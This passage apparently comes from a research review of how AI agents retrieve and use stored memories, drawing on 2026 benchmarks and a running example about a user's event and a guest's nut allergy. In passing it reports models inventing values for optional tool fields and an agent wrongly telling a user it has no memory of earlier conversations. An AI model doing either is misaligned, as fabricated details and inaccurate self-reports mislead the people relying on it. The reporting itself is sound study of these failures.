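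In the tests with revised facts, a search by meaning retrieved the latest value for GPT-4.1 mini in 55 episodes. The program that traced values recorded that the agent used it in 30 of them and did not use it in the other 25, or 45%. The sample is small, and the program sometimes missed a correct value because the agent had written it in a different format. A person checked 100 episodes and disagreed with the program on seven, all of which it had wrongly recorded as not using the value. The agent therefore probably failed to use the retrieved value in somewhat less than 45% of episodes.

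The recordings suggest that the agent went wrong because the search returned the old and new amounts side by side, with nothing to show which was current. The agent averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. (When a task needed several facts, agents tended to act on those closest to the wording of the request.) A memory store that overwrote old values avoided the conflict. With it, the agent completed 75 to 100% of the tasks involving revised facts, depending on the type of work, compared with 35 to 70% with search. In a check on customer-support tasks with the newer model Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% with the overwriting store and 75% with search.

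Overwriting a stored amount can destroy a true entry if the update is mistaken. Software could get most of the benefit of overwriting by keeping the old amount in the store, marking it as superseded, and showing the agent only the current one.

An agent can have good reason not to act on a remembered value. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full transcripts, it completed only 75% of the refund tasks, while the three models in the main tests completed them all. Opus quoted the remembered amounts but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new figure was the customer's word and its own confirmations. A human clerk might well do the same. Opus used the record to decide what to do, but its caution counts as a failure in a test that measures only completed refunds.

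### Answers that need many sessions

Using one fact is easier than combining many. Mara might ask for a full brief for Alder Kitchen, with the guest numbers, the allergy, the budget, the timetable and access to the kitchen all drawn from different sessions. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) has 1,717 test cases of this sort, in areas such as personal finance and fitness coaching. Two judge models scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. The reference answer was written from the relevant sessions alone and counted as a 10.

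Finding more of the relevant sessions improved the answers, but many still scored poorly. When a plain search recovered at least 80% of the relevant sessions, average scores ranged from 6.4 for conversations about mental health to 7.9 for finance. Of the mental-health answers in this group, 53% scored 6 or lower, the range in which the judges saw a clear loss. The search could still have missed up to a fifth of the relevant sessions, so some low scores may be due to missing sessions rather than the model's failure to use what it read.

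In a second experiment, Qing and colleagues supplied all the relevant sessions and then added irrelevant ones. Some of these shared names and vocabulary with the relevant sessions but concerned something else. About two such sessions were enough to lower three models' quality scores by a quarter. With 40, the models kept between 47% and 57% of their original scores. Scores fell for every model, though less for larger ones.

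The first part of that drop is probably exaggerated. With no irrelevant sessions, the answer being scored was a judge's light paraphrase of the reference, which guaranteed a score near the top. Once other sessions were added, the model wrote its own answer, and a good brief for a caterer can score lower because it selects and arranges the facts differently from the reference. The comparison between kinds of irrelevant session doesn't have this problem. Adding ten similar sessions lowered scores by 8 to 19 points more than adding ten unrelated ones did.

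Mem0 had done very well with single preferences but did worst here. It retained 17.3% of the reference quality, while a plain search of the original conversations retained about 59%. A one-line fact is easy to act on, but a long answer also needs details that extraction discards. Qing and colleagues deliberately kept questions whose answers got worse when sessions were missing, which makes their test especially hard for systems that compress conversations.

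### When the fact never arrived

An answer that omits a stored fact looks the same to the user whether or not the fact reached the model. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, examined 100 failures by their own memory system for fictional characters, in conversations where the character should have drawn on shared history. In 36 of them, the relevant memory had never reached the model that wrote the reply. Judging by the replies alone would have wrongly attributed these failures to the model.

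The other 64 replies left out a memory that was in the model's input. Jia and colleagues also supplied the correct memories directly. Given the correct memories, the model failed 153 of the 310 test situations but answered 96.7% of direct factual questions.

This supports the distinction between knowing a fact and using it, but some of the 153 failures may be matters of taste. To pass, a reply had to include a detail or action that depended on the shared history. If a user says they feel low, a kind reply that doesn't mention last week's interview would fail, even though many friends would say the same thing. Ignoring a nut allergy would be much less open to interpretation. People agreed with the judge model on only 80% of a sample of these replies.

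*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven memory systems on tasks such as booking "that flight", where the agent had to fill in details from earlier conversations. In the stronger systems, a larger share of failures came from facts the agent retrieved but did not use, though missed retrievals were still the largest category.

Better retrieval can raise the share of failures caused by non-use even if the agent uses retrieved facts at the same rate. Suppose an agent uses 60% of the facts it receives. If retrieval succeeds for 50 of 100 requests, 50 fail because the fact is missing and 20 because the agent doesn't use it, so non-use accounts for 29% of failures. If retrieval succeeds for 80 requests, missing facts cause 20 failures and non-use causes 32. Non-use then accounts for 62% of failures, although the total has fallen from 70 to 52.

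Shen and colleagues also found that models often embellished by making up a plausible value for an optional setting instead of leaving it at the tool's default. The models failed to notice that the user had never chosen a value in any earlier conversation, and unrelated text in the history sometimes prompted the made-up one. An agent ordering Mara's cake might, for example, fill in an optional "flavour" field with almond.

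### Position matters less than similar text

A well-known explanation for why models don't use retrieved facts is that they neglect the middle of a long text, an effect called "lost in the middle". In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still happens by giving models a question with twenty documents, one of which contained the answer, and changing that document's position. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. They also found that position barely affected models that reason at length before answering.

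In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with a harder test, in which they placed a maths problem among other maths problems. When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions and the text was about 64,000 tokens long, the model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems at the end of the text but 8% in the middle. Under the same conditions, the accuracy of three of four newer models varied by at most 6 percentage points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points.

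Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% at the end. This indicates that the models could do the sums but lost track of which problem to solve.

Mara's situation partly resembles both tests. Her request comes at the end of the prompt, so the agent won't lose track of the task the way Zhang and colleagues' models did. But the entry it needs may be among similar ones about other guests and meals. Similar entries are probably a greater danger to a strong model than position in the prompt.

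Shen and colleagues found a dip in scores for facts from the middle of a conversation history. One system's score fell from about 36 to about 25 out of 100 when the earliest relevant fact came from the second quarter of the history. But these systems searched the history and put only the results in the prompt, so the dip could come from the search and not from a fact's position in the prompt.

### Competition from the weights

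Ha and colleagues describe how a model can use general knowledge to fill in a missing personal fact, and it may also favor general knowledge when the fact is present. In Feng and colleagues' tests, when GPT-4o-mini read the whole history, it acted more often on preferences that fit a stereotype of the user than on those that went against it. With memory systems, the pattern reversed. A short retrieved fact seems to override a stereotype more reliably than the same information spread through 30,000 tokens.

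An agent could order the almond cake without relying on a stereotype about Mara. If almond cake is a common choice for events and few cake requests in the training data mentioned an allergy, ordering it is the typical response, and the memory entry about the allergy has to outweigh that tendency.

### "I have no memory of previous conversations"

For a long time, a chatbot that said it could not remember earlier conversations was usually right. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined chat logs in which people assumed the model had a memory it lacked. One user asked, "do you remember our last convo?", and the model indicated that it did not. Models that learned this reply may keep giving it after software gives them a memory store.

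None of the studies discussed here measures how often this happens, but one developer has published a case. The developer told an agent about completing a course and added, "I don't know if you knew that". The agent replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations. But its prompt contained a message the developer had sent six days before, which mentioned the same course and was labelled as part of a previous conversation. The next day, the agent referred to its stored memories without being asked.

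The developer searched the log for particular phrases and found one such denial in 88 calls with memories present. The search could have missed denials worded differently, and one system isn't enough to estimate a general rate.

Habit is only one possible explanation. The developer's remark invited the stock reply. The agent might also have overlooked the memories at the end of a long prompt, or not treated text supplied by software as its own memory. An experiment could help separate these explanations by varying where the memories appear, their heading and whether the user invites a denial. Behnam and colleagues found that the heading "memories" made models mention the past more often, which suggests that the heading is worth testing.

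### Reminding the agent at the right moment

If an agent retrieves a fact but doesn't use it, repeating the fact just before the decision may help. When Zhang and colleagues put a second copy of a maths problem at the end of an 8,000-token text, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal scores. A second copy in the middle helped much less.

The agent can also repeat the facts itself. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), an agent had to satisfy five constraints in a conversation whose earlier turns dropped out of its context window. Without help it satisfied none. When instructed to restate every constraint in every reply, it satisfied all five in all twenty runs. That test concerned facts that had left the window. Restating hundreds of facts would be unwieldy, but the five or six that matter most for Mara's event would fit easily in each reply.

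Jia and colleagues added a step that identifies why a memory matters now. A small trained model reads the conversation and the stored memories, infers what the user needs, and selects memories that support that inference. The character passed 59% of the test situations with this step, and 51% when given the correct memories without it. Replacing the trained model with a general-purpose one lowered the result to 42%, so the step may help less when the model isn't trained for it.

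Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, gave the job of reminding to a second agent. They describe "behavioral state decay", in which information from earlier in a long task stops influencing the agent's decisions even though it may still be in the context window. Their memory agent watches the main agent work. At each step, it does the following:

1. Read the task, the last eight messages and its own notes.
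2. Update the notes, which cover requirements, facts about the environment, and what the main agent has already tried.
3. Either write a short reminder for the main agent's next step or stay silent.

In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records listed them as a regular member. Working without the memory agent, the main agent paid compensation based on the claim. The memory agent, when added, reminded it to rely on the records. Reminders often worked best just before an action that would change something, such as a booking.

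Wu and colleagues tried several variations on 278 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 served as the memory agent.

| What the main agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% |
| All the memory agent's notes, at every step | 58.6% |
| Facts retrieved by Mem0 | 60.8% |
| Reminders from an agent that kept no notes | 60.8% |
| Reminders only when the memory agent chose to give them | 61.2% |
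| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |

Every kind of help was better than none, but the results hardly support the idea that the memory agent must choose when to give reminders. Constant reminders did just as well overall as selective ones. Selective reminders did better on airline tasks, by 78% to 72%, but that is a difference of three tasks out of 50. Reminders from an agent without notes were nearly as good, so some of the benefit may come from having a stronger model look over the work. When Opus 4.6 did the tasks itself, reminders raised its score by only 2.5 points. In separate tests on command-line tasks, a 27-billion-parameter open model was slightly harmful as a memory agent until the researchers trained it.

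Timing matters more when the reminder goes to a person, because Mara would soon turn off a feature that sent unnecessary reminders, while another agent could easily ignore them. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tested whether models could offer help from memory at the right moment without being asked. Given the full history, GPT-5.3-Chat often brought up something related, but it interjected at almost every point. The best model met the full standard for timely help only 6.1% of the time.

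The natural time to remind the agent about the allergy is just before it orders her cake. The ordering tool could do this by requiring a list of the guests' dietary needs. But some agents in *SEAM* stated the budget and still exceeded it, so the tool should also compare the list with the cake's ingredients and reject the order if they conflict.

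## Telling a failure to find from a failure to use

If Mara's agent orders an almond cake, its maintainer needs to know whether the allergy entry reached the model. If the entry didn't reach the model, the search or the entry itself needs work, and reminding the model to respect stored facts won't help. If the model had the entry and didn't use it, retrieving more entries won't help. Three studies from 2026 on which failure is more common seem to contradict each other.

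*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, by Yuan, Su and Yao, found that retrieval was the main problem. They stored the LoCoMo conversations as raw chunks of three turns, extracted facts, or one summary per session, and searched each store by meaning, by keyword, or by both with a model reranking the results. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions from the top five entries. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with the combined search. The storage method usually mattered less. The paper reports differences of 3 to 8 points, but with keyword search, summaries beat extracted facts by 13 points. In all nine combinations, GPT-5-mini failed to use a retrieved entry on only 4 to 8% of questions.

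*MemSyco-Bench* reports nearly the opposite. Across three memory systems, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *MemTrace* that when systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing.

### Shares of questions and shares of errors

Part of the gap comes from the denominator. Yuan and colleagues give non-use as a percentage of all questions, while *MemSyco-Bench* gives it as a percentage of errors. Let $r$ be the share of all questions lost to retrieval failure, $u$ the share lost to non-use, and $c$ the share where the answer contradicts the retrieved record. Two other figures follow:

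$$\text{non-use as a share of errors} = \frac{u}{r+u+c}, \qquad \text{non-use once retrieval succeeds} = \frac{u}{1-r}$$

| Setup | Retrieval failure ($r$) | Non-use ($u$) | Contradiction ($c$) | Non-use as a share of errors | Non-use once retrieval succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks, combined search (best) | 11.4% | 6.2% | 1.2% | 33% | 7.0% |
| Raw chunks, keyword search | 35.3% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
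| Extracted facts, keyword search (worst) | 46.3% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 8% | 7.3% |

Non-use makes up 8% of the errors in the worst setup and a third in the best one, but the model used what it received about equally well in both (last column). Better retrieval raised its share only by removing other errors, as in the earlier example of an agent that uses 60% of the facts it receives.

The true figures for non-use may be slightly higher. People who checked 200 of the wrong answers attributed 39 to non-use, while the judge model attributed 31. The retrieval category also includes failures on facts that the software never stored in enough detail, so a better search could not fix all of them. Neither correction would raise a third to 61%.

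### Using a memory too much

*MemSyco-Bench* also measures over-use of memory. In three of its five tasks, the agent should not base its answer on the memory alone. For example, a user who has always associated Australia with Sydney asks for the country's capital. Another user likes a familiar product called Model Atlas, but the evidence shows that Model Boreal is better for the task. An agent that answers "Sydney" or recommends Atlas has failed after retrieval by relying too much on the memory. The 61–62% figure therefore includes both over-use and non-use.

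The systems also differ widely, which the combined figure doesn't show. In the task where a preference conflicts with evidence, A-Mem retrieved both every time and still answered wrongly in 74% of cases, so all its errors came after retrieval. LightMem lacked the necessary evidence and answered wrongly in 96% of cases.

The same researchers examined four older tests, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and found that retrieval was the main problem. Between 47.4% and 66.1% of all cases failed without sufficient evidence in the retrieved text, while only 5.8% to 13.7% failed with sufficient evidence. Even if the lowest rate of the first kind of failure and the highest rate of the second came from the same test, no more than about 22% of its errors came after retrieval. That is close to what Yuan and colleagues found. The older tests mostly ask for a fact that the user once stated, so finding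 that fact is nearly enough to answer correctly. *MemSyco-Bench* was built from cases that require more than finding a stored fact.

The answering model matters too. The 61–62% figure comes from Qwen3-8B, a small model. In the task about changed preferences, A-Mem's accuracy was 24% with Qwen3-8B and 73% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although both models worked from the same stored memories.

Tasks can also make retrieval harder. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested the same facts with direct questions ("Who is my current nutritionist?") and with requests that depended on those facts, such as drafting an email to the nutritionist about a meal plan. Agents were less accurate on the requests. In systems that search a store, the extra errors arose mainly at retrieval, because the agent had to work out what to search for. Mara's cake order is a request of this kind,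 so the fact that it calls for judgment doesn't show which stage failed.

### One relevant entry, or all of them

Yuan and colleagues' judge recorded non-use whenever the system had retrieved at least one relevant entry and still answered incorrectly. When a question needs several entries, this rule can count a failure to find the others as a failure to use. Zhu and colleagues give an example of such a question. A user has a budget app called PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. Alex, someone else the user mentions, has an app called CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When the user asks which banking service their own app works with, six of seven memory systems answer "StarlingBank".

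The simplest of these systems searched the raw messages. It found the message that named PennyTrack and the one that mentioned ZephyrBank. It also found "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank", but not the messages showing that "it" was CoinWatch and that CoinWatch was Alex's. Because the search had returned relevant messages, Yuan and colleagues' rule would classify this as a failure of use. Zhu and colleagues call it a retrieval failure, because the model answered correctly once they supplied the missing messages.

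Their label is more useful for choosing a repair. Mara's agent might retrieve the allergy entry together with "She's fine with nuts now", but not the message showing that "she" is a colleague who isn't coming. A stronger model might flag that sentence as doubtful, but retrieving the messages around it is the more reliable repair.

### Evidence within reach

*MemTrace* uses an even looser standard. Long and colleagues asked repeatedly about 835 facts and test items on 20 fictional users as the conversation history grew. For a fact that changes, such as a user's job, they asked what was true now, what had been true earlier, and how it had changed.

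To find out why answers were wrong, the researchers checked whether a simple, separate search could find the session containing the answer to each of 300 questions. The search failed for 21. Of the other 279, the memory system they examined had answered 59 correctly and 220 wrongly, and those 220 wrong answers are about ten times the 21 failed searches.

However, finding the right session is not the same as showing the model the right passage. When Long and colleagues gave a model the evidence directly, it answered about 81% of those 220 questions correctly. The 241 errors therefore divide roughly as follows:

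| What happened | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The separate search could not find the session | 21 | 9% |
| The search could find it, and supplying the evidence fixed the answer | 178 | 74% |
| The search could find it, and supplying the evidence did not help | 42 | 17% |

Only the last row clearly shows a model failing with the fact in its context window, and its 17% is within the range from Yuan and colleagues' study. That figure is a minimum because supplying the evidence alone also removes irrelevant text, so in some of the 178 cases the model may have had the right passage but overlooked it among others. Long and colleagues describe the tenfold ratio as directional because it depends on the search they used for checking.

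Other results from *MemTrace* are better evidence that systems fail to use information they have. Three of its systems put the whole history in the context window, so the information needed to answer was certainly there. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B, still got 232 of the 279 questions wrong.

Questions with a false premise are another case. Mem0 corrected the premise only 14.6% of the time when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. In a check of 40 such questions for one user, a highly relevant memory was among the top three results for 32 of them, so the model usually had the information it needed. Mem0's score rose to 59.8% when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers instead. Changing the model doesn't always help (another system's score fell by ten points), but here the answering model was clearly a large part of the problem. Similarly, if Mara wrote, "Nobody has any allergies, so go ahead with the almond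 cake," her agent would have to both know about the allergy and contradict her.

### Replacing one stage at a time

An oracle test avoids many of these arguments over labels, because it measures how much each repair would help. Zhu and colleagues put the same questions to an agent under three conditions:

1. The agent works as normal, with accuracy $A_1$.
2. A perfect search returns the relevant entries from the agent's own store, with accuracy $A_2$.
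3. The researchers supply the relevant original messages, bypassing both the store and the search, with accuracy $A_3$.

The differences give the errors at each stage:

$$\text{retrieval} = A_2 - A_1, \qquad \text{writing} = A_3 - A_2, \qquad \text{use} = 1 - A_3$$

Suppose a tester asks Mara's agent 100 questions about past sessions and it gets 60 right. It gets 75 right with a perfect search and 90 right with the original messages.

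| Stage | Calculation | Points lost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 75 − 60 | 15 | The store contains the allergy, but the search returns notes about the venue |
| Writing | 90 − 75 | 15 | The summary of 12 March left out the choice of Alder Kitchen |
| Use | 100 − 90 | 10 | The model reads Mara's message about the allergy and still gives the wrong answer |

On these numbers, replacing only the model would recover at most about 10 points, while improving the memory system could recover up to 30. Feng and colleagues did a similar analysis case by case, sorting 722 failures by what it took to fix them.

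Six systems got the ZephyrBank question wrong, and a perfect search corrected three of them. The other three, including Mem0, needed the original messages to answer correctly. Mem0 had stored the sentence about StarlingBank without recording what "it" referred to, and had stored nothing linking ZephyrBank to PennyTrack, so no search of its store could have found the answer.

Better writing alone might gain fewer than the 15 points attributed to writing, because the agent's ordinary search might still miss some of the improved entries. Those questions would then move into the retrieval row. The totals are also net figures. A gain of 15 could mean that the perfect search corrected 20 answers and made 5 others wrong, so the tester should compare the runs question by question.

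A perfect search also makes the model's job easier by removing clutter. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect by adding the necessary evidence to whatever the agent had retrieved. After 50 sessions, Mem0's error rate at the use stage was 2% with clean evidence and 20% when the same evidence was mixed with Mem0's own results. A plain search of raw messages had a 2% error rate either way. The 10 points in Mara's example are therefore a minimum, and some of the points assigned to retrieval or writing may be failures to pick out a fact that was already there.

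Studies also need to define what counts as a perfect search. Zhu and colleagues' version returned the right answer along with competing ones, such as both the current value and an old one, and left the model to choose between them. If the search had returned only the right answer, fewer errors would count as failures to use. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Mem0 was right 53% of the time when it retrieved only the user's updated preference, but 26% when it also retrieved the old one.

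### The same question without memory

A simpler control is to ask the same question with the memory system off. Yuan and colleagues did this for every question and had a judge decide whether memory had improved the answer, made it worse, changed it without affecting whether it was right, or left it unchanged, which they labelled "ignored".

That label is too strong. Unchanged answers made up 29.2% of the total in the setup with the worst retrieval and 6.6% in the one with the best. Both setups used the same model, so greater attention to the retrieved text probably explains little of the difference. With poor retrieval, the model more often received nothing useful and answered both times that it lacked the information. An answer can also stay the same because it was already right. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence of non-use only if the fact reached the model and should have changed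 the answer.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the right fact either. An irrelevant entry can change an answer, and so can chance. In this study, the model also had to try its best when it had memory, even if the entries were insufficient, but could say that it didn't have enough information when it had no memory. Some answers may have changed because of this difference in instructions alone.

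The control is very useful for exposing tests that don't need memory. In *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents helped 50 simulated users with 31 tasks each. Agents with memory completed about 99.9% of the tasks, and so did an agent without memory, so the tasks couldn't distinguish a good memory system from a useless one. The MemGym researchers found the same problem in their early trial.

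### In the store but out of reach

Ma and colleagues expected this and examined the memory stores directly. Each simulated user had 31 hidden characteristics, such as caution with money, and the tasks gave the user a natural occasion to reveal each one without being asked. A user might ask for help deciding whether to pay off a loan early, then insist on keeping several months of expenses in reserve. A model then tried to reconstruct the characteristics, once from the whole store and once from the five entries that the system's own search returned.

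The table covers characteristics that the model recovered or that a judge found the user had revealed.

| Memory system | Recovered from the whole store | Recovered from five search results |
|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 67.1% | 50.6% |
| Mem0 | 66.0% | 47.8% |
| A-Mem | 65.5% | 57.1% |

Searching lost between 8 and 18 points' worth of the characteristics that could be recovered from the store. The store that preserved the most was not the easiest to search. A-Mem, which writes linked notes, lost the least in search. Concrete events were harder to recover from these systems' search results than preferences about how the assistant should behave, scoring 0.24 to 0.35 out of 1 compared with 0.72 to 0.74. Mara's choice of a caterer is closer to an event than to a preference of this kind.

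The errors that remained with the whole store are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues call them memory failures, but the raw-message system had stored every word and still missed a third of the characteristics, so its misses can't be due to information lost when writing to the store. Either the model failed to infer the characteristic from the conversation, or the user had never made it clear. People who checked 30 of the supposed memory failures agreed that the user had revealed the relevant information in 22 of them.

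Reading the whole store can also be an imperfect search. A fourth system, Mem-T, stored so much that its memory overflowed the model's context window. It scored 0.13 with the whole store and 0.47 with five search results. A developer who treated the whole-store score as the score for perfect search would calculate a negative figure for Mem-T's retrieval errors.

### When the request doesn't resemble the fact

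The hardest case to diagnose from outside is very close to Mara's. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a user with a tree-nut allergy who asks about macarons, which traditionally contain almond flour. One memory system, xMemory, correctly stated the allergy when asked and then recommended macarons. The agent appears to have known about the allergy and ignored it.

Li and colleagues built 125 tasks like this and inserted each fact into the middle of a long history, with 38 further sessions before the request. They tested six memory systems, each with two embedding models, and used GPT-5-mini to write the answers. Three checks separated the possible explanations:

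| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact directly | Whether the system stored it and can find it on demand | 76–100% |
| Inspect the context window during the indirect request | Whether the search delivered the fact | 1–12% |
| Put the fact in the context window | Whether the model can make the connection | 84% |

These were overwhelmingly retrieval failures. The model could usually connect a nut allergy with macarons, but the relevant memory was seldom retrieved. The six systems handled only 3.2 to 14.4% of the indirect requests correctly, and the best plain search handled 16.0%.

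As with Mara's request for a dessert, nothing in the wording links the search to the allergy. The model could make the connection, but it receives only what the search returns. An agent could first consider possible hazards and then search for "nut allergy", but it would have to guess which of many possible facts about the user might matter. One system that could search for up to fifteen steps still scored only 4.8% and 7.2%. For a known risk, the software can run a preset search, such as checking for allergies before any food order. That would protect Mara's guest, but it wouldn't help a cat owner who asks about lilies, which can poison cats.

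Li and colleagues deliberately discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request were too similar, so these scores don't describe ordinary requests. They also didn't penalise needless warnings, and GPT-5-mini judged its own answers. Some answers were correct without the stored fact. With the smaller embedding model, HippoRAG 2 handled 8.8% of requests correctly, although the fact reached the context window in only 0.8%. Generally cautious replies about allergens might account for some of these, and a run without memory would show how many.

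Li and colleagues then tried a system with no search. After each session, a model rewrote a file of up to 200 lines about the user, and the software put the whole file in every prompt. This raised the score on indirect requests to 68.8%. The system also answered 98.4% of the direct questions, so the file nearly always contained the fact. Most of the remaining failures were therefore failures to use the fact. These made up a much larger share of errors than they did with search, although the agent got far more requests right.

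A permanent file has limited space, and rewriting it after every session risks the kind of damage that Zhang and colleagues found in repeatedly revised memories. It also has to contain the right facts. MemoryOS already places a user profile in every prompt, but even with the larger embedding model, the relevant fact was in its context window for only 7.2% of the tasks. Mara's software should keep her guest's allergy in the file and can leave the caterers' prices to the search.
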